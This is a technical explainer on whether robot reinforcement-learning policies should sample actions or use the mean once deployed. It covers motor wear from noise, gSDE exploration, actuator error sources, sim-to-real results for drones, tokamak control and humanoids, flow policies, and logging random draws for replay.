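The difference between two independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ has a standard deviation of √2 σ. Suppose a humanoid's policy samples a joint's target angle with σ = 0.05 radians, and the low-level controller applies 100 newton-metres of torque per radian of error. The torque then typically jumps up or down by about 7 newton-metres from one policy step to the next, even if the robot is standing still, and the motor and gears have to absorb these jumps.

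The joint moves much less than commanded because its inertia averages out rapid changes. If a joint's response has a time constant of 50 milliseconds, the standard deviation of its movement is about 44 percent of the commands' standard deviation at 50 actions per second, but only 14 percent at 500. A higher control rate therefore subjects the motor to more reversals but moves the joint less.

In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) identify this filtering as a problem for exploration, because successive random pushes cancel before they move the robot to new states. The filtering could also make sampling look harmless after training. A robot may follow nearly the same path with sampled actions as with deterministic ones, yet wear out its motors faster, so a hardware comparison should record motor currents or torques as well as movement.

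Turning sampling off doesn't guarantee smooth commands. *Synergistic Action and Style Priors for Learning Legged Locomotion* (2024) reports that a four-legged robot vibrated at high frequency unless training penalized rapid changes in the action. Sampling can cause such vibrations, but so can a deterministic policy that reacts sharply to small changes in its sensor readings.

### Smoother exploration

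Raffin and colleagues' method, generalized state-dependent exploration (gSDE), replaces the independent draws with a random function of the robot's state:

a = μ(s) + Θz(s).

Here μ(s) is the mean action, z(s) is the output of the policy network's last hidden layer, and Θ is a matrix of random numbers. The computer redraws Θ only every n steps. Between redraws, the same state always gets the same action, and the noise changes smoothly as the robot moves. Redrawing at every step (n = 1) makes the noise independent from step to step again, while keeping Θ for a whole episode limits how much the robot explores.

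They tested SAC with several kinds of exploration on four simulated robots in PyBullet, another physics simulator. To measure smoothness, they used a continuity cost:

C = 100 × average of [(aₜ₊₁ − aₜ)/range]².

C is 0 for a constant action and 100 for one that jumps from one limit to the other at every step. For independent noise with standard deviation σ around a constant mean, on a scale from −1 to 1, C is 50σ², so a standard deviation of 0.3 gives 4.5.

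The table gives the average return over ten training runs, with the continuity cost during training in brackets. The returns come from test episodes that used the mean action.

| Exploration | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,562 (2.6) | 2,600 (2.0) | 1,661 (1.8) | 2,216 (1.8) |
| Independent noise | 2,994 (4.8) | 3,394 (5.1) | 2,434 (3.6) | 2,225 (3.6) |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise | 2,692 (2.9) | 2,849 (2.3) | 2,200 (2.1) | 2,089 (2.0) |
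| gSDE, redrawn every 8 steps | 2,850 (4.1) | 3,459 (3.9) | 2,646 (2.4) | 2,341 (2.5) |
| gSDE, redrawn every 64 steps | 2,970 (3.5) | 3,160 (3.5) | 2,476 (2.0) | 2,324 (2.3) |

gSDE with a redraw every 8 steps reduced the continuity cost by 15 to 33 percent compared with independent noise. Most of the differences in return between these two methods are small enough to be due to chance. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise was even smoother, but it lowered the return on all four robots.

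The hardware test used a flexible robot neck that four tendons pull into position. The agent changed the force on each tendon by up to 5 newtons, thirty times a second. Raffin and colleagues first tried independent noise but had to stop early, because the rapid changes would have broken the tendons by rubbing them against their bearings. They then trained one controller with gSDE for two hours, and another for two hours with a filter that removed most changes faster than two cycles per second.

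| Controller | Position error | Orientation error | Average change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| gSDE | 2.65 mm | 2.85° | 0.20° |
| SAC with filter | 1.98 mm | 3.53° | 0.38° |
| Existing model-based controller | 1.32 mm | 2.90° | 0.16° |

The gSDE controller was about half as jittery as the filtered one and similarly precise. However, this comparison used a single test trajectory. The reward also included a small penalty for abrupt actions, so exploration was not the only influence on smoothness.

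Raffin and colleagues also used gSDE to train a four-legged robot in about eight hours of interaction and a radio-controlled car in under half an hour, both without a simulator. Exploration during training damaged the tendons, but sampling actions after training would stress a machine in the same way if the policy's distribution stayed as wide.

### Errors in real actuators

The difference between a commanded and an executed action usually has a physical cause that lasts longer than one control step. Swift, for example, takes about 40 milliseconds to turn a sensor reading into an action, and travels 1.1 metres in that time at 100 kilometres per hour. If a command varies smoothly between −1 and 1, completing two cycles a second, a 40-millisecond delay makes the executed command wrong by up to 0.5. The error is largest while the command is changing fastest and almost disappears as the command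 reverses direction.

Falling battery voltage causes a slowly changing error. The electronics that drive Swift's motors don't use feedback to hold a set speed, so the same command turns the propellers more slowly as the voltage drops. Lift is proportional to the square of propeller speed, so a 5 percent loss of speed removes about 10 percent of the lift, and the loss persists while the voltage stays low. If the error were instead independent noise at each step with a standard deviation of 10 percent, its average over 100 steps would have a standard deviation of only about 1 percent. A policy that tolerates such noise may therefore still lose height when the battery is low.

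Motor limits cause correlated errors across motors. When one of Swift's motors would exceed its limit, the flight controller scales down the signals to all four, which preserves control of the drone's rotation but reduces thrust. Unlike independent noise on each motor, this error affects every motor at once and occurs only when the policy's command would push a motor past its limit.

Backlash is the play between gear teeth. When the torque changes direction, the motor has to cross the gap before the load moves, so the error depends on which way the gears last turned. Sampling can make this worse when the mean torque is near zero, because independent draws keep changing the sign of the commanded torque and the teeth may cross the gap many times a second.

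TCV's power supplies had an even less random fault. A supply could get stuck at zero current for an extended period if the controller commanded too little voltage when reversing the current in a coil. To address this, the developers penalized currents near zero during training, and the policy learned to command higher voltages when reversing the current. Training with Gaussian noise on the voltage would not have led to this behavior, because the noise would not have reproduced the fault.

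Kaufmann and colleagues measured two kinds of error in real flights, using motion capture to record the drone's true position. The differences between its real and simulated motion were largely deterministic, while the errors in its estimates of its own position and speed were random. To correct the simulated motion, they used the average acceleration error from the five most similar moments in the recorded flights. Three flights, or about 50 seconds of data, were enough.

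### Action noise and transfer from simulation

These measurements suggest that independent action noise in training is a poor substitute for a model of the actual errors, but they don't test this directly. A direct test would compare, on the robot, policies that differ only in whether they were trained with the noise, and none of the hardware projects above reports one. The policies in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* all trained with the same fixed noise, so their results cannot isolate its effect. TCV's simulator gave the power supplies a fixed delay, a fixed bias and an offset that changed with each episode. The controller transferred successfully, but that doesn't show which of these features mattered.

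In simulation, Kaufmann and colleagues compared a policy trained with randomized dynamics and observations, one trained without randomization, and Swift's policy, which they had fine-tuned with the measured errors. All three could complete the track in an idealized simulator. With realistic aerodynamics or realistic sensor errors, only Swift's policy completed a lap.

The comparison gives Swift an advantage because the other policies had no data from real flights. When Kaufmann and colleagues gave every method the measured sensor errors, the others got further round the track, but only Swift completed it reliably. This result supports measuring a machine's errors over randomizing its properties broadly, but it provides little evidence about action noise in particular.

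Shi and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the actions during training and removed it afterwards. This lowered performance in simulation, and on the G1's rough-terrain task it made training unstable after about a quarter of the planned steps. Their policies already explored by sampling, so the extra noise may have been too much. They did not test how the added noise affected transfer to the robot.

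### Diffusion and flow policies

Many recent robot policies that imitate human demonstrations are diffusion or flow policies, which turn a random starting vector into an action or a short sequence of actions. No simple formula gives their most probable action, so an engineer who wants deterministic behavior can fix the starting vector instead.

A common training method, flow matching, shows what this does. Let ε be the starting draw and m an action from the demonstrations. Training connects them by a straight line:

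xₜ = (1 − t)ε + tm, with t running from 0 to 1.

The network learns the velocity v, which is the average of m − ε among all the lines that pass through a given point. At t = 0, the starting point contains no information about m. The velocity there is therefore the mean action minus ε, and a single full step lands on

ε + v(ε, 0) = mean action.

The initial random sample cancels out, so a perfectly trained policy that takes only one step always returns the mean action, even if that mean falls between two good actions.

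When the sampler takes many small steps, the action depends on the initial noise draw. If the actions for a given observation follow a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, an initial draw of ε produces the action μ + σε. Starting from zero produces the mean. Fixing ε at 1.5 produces an action 1.5 standard deviations above the mean every time, which pushes the robot persistently in one direction. A fixed draw makes the policy repeatable, but it doesn't necessarily produce the policy's best or most typical action.

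Deployed policies often take only four or five sampling steps to save time, which also changes the distribution of actions. For a Gaussian with σ = 0.1, four equal steps would leave a standard deviation of only about 0.03. The policy's actions are then less random than the distribution it learned, even if it makes a fresh draw every time.

*Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (Saied, Vernade et al., 2026) compared several ways of running two flow policies, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, on 50 simulated household tasks with 50 episodes each. Two versions replaced the network's last layer with a small module that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each movement.

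| Execution | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, fresh draws | 58.2% | 23.1% |
| Original policy, one step | 55.8% | 19.3% |
| Predicted mean only | 56.6% | 19.7% |
| Sampling from predicted Gaussian | 57.6% | 21.9% |

Sampling from the Gaussian did slightly better than taking its mean, but the gain was less than two standard errors for both policies. The mean-only version still sampled yes-or-no commands, so it was not fully deterministic. In a more controlled test on 16 of the tasks, Saied and colleagues estimated the mean by averaging many draws from the original policy, then executed that mean with and without added noise. Noise raised the success rate by 3.3 percentage points for GR00T and 4.9 for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, but both 95 percent confidence intervals included zero. An earlier Xiaomi policy, tested on a separate set of ten long tasks, succeeded 96.0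 percent of the time with one-step execution and 95.4 percent with sampling from a Gaussian.

The mean probably works well because the action distributions are close to Gaussian. Saied and colleagues checked this at 300 observations for each of two policies and found small errors, so the mean may rarely fall between two good actions in these policies. Sampling can still change behavior over a whole task, because a small early deviation can affect what the robot does next. In a lunch-packing task, three of 32 sampled attempts succeeded, and those three moved the objects in two different orders.

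A hardware test would also have to account for computing time. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 took 220 milliseconds to choose its actions, while the Gaussian version took 115 because it needed only one pass through the part of the network that generates actions. On a real robot, a one-pass policy might do better because it reacts sooner, whether or not it samples.

The closest hardware evidence comes from Shi and colleagues' humanoid. Its policies are normalizing flows, which also transform a random starting vector into an action. Their deterministic versions start from zero, the most probable vector. The resulting action need not be the most probable one, because the network can shift the peak of the distribution, as tanh does in SAC.

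### Few trials and unpublished failures

Trials on hardware are slow and can break the machine, so most studies run too few to detect differences in rare failures. Swift lost four of its 25 races (16 percent) by hitting a gate. If switching between mean and sampled actions halved that rate, detecting the change with 80 percent probability at the usual 5 percent significance level would take about 250 races with each version.

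Developers also tend to change several things at once. The fine-tuning that prepared Swift for real flight corrected both sensor errors and motion errors, and Swift's reward penalized abrupt actions. A successful race is evidence that the whole system works, but it doesn't show how much each of these choices contributed.

Failures are probably under-reported as well. If a robot shakes with sampling on, its developers are likely to turn sampling off and treat the episode as debugging. Raffin and colleagues' account of the damaged tendons is valuable partly because such accounts are uncommon. Developers who never try sampling on hardware also won't discover the cases where it would help, such as when a robot repeats the same failed movement.

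### Logging random draws

A log of the random draws lets an engineer find out whether sampling caused a particular failure. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Retriever*, a software framework for robots, write a sampled action as

a = f(z, ε),

where z is the policy's input and ε is the random draw. Once ε is in the log, the action is an ordinary function of recorded quantities.

For example, suppose a joint's mean torque was 0.2, its standard deviation was 0.3 and the draw was 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, giving a command of 0.95. If a sensor measured a torque of 0.6, a reader could tell from the log that sampling added 0.75 to the mean and that the motor delivered 0.35 less than commanded. A draw at least that high occurs about once in 160 samples, or roughly every three seconds at 50 actions per second, so it would not be suspicious in itself.

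Recording the draws takes little space. For 29 joints at 50 actions per second, with four bytes per number, the draws fill about 21 megabytes an hour. A random seed, the number from which a computer generates a series of draws, takes up almost no space, but it reproduces the right actions only if the software uses the draws in the same order.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a replay gives the same outputs if the code and starting state are unchanged and the log contains the inputs and either the seeds or the random outputs. The log must also record when each part of the program ran and when its results became available, including any late or skipped steps, because a camera image that arrives a few milliseconds later can change the next action and everything after it. The guarantee covers the sequence of events but not the exact rounding of calculations on a graphics processor, so storing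 the actions too is safer.

An engineer can also replay the recorded inputs with sampling turned off to see what the mean action would have been at the moment of failure. This works for only one decision at a time, because a different action would have led to different observations, which the log doesn't contain. To find out whether the mean action would have prevented the failure, the engineer needs a simulator or another run on the robot.
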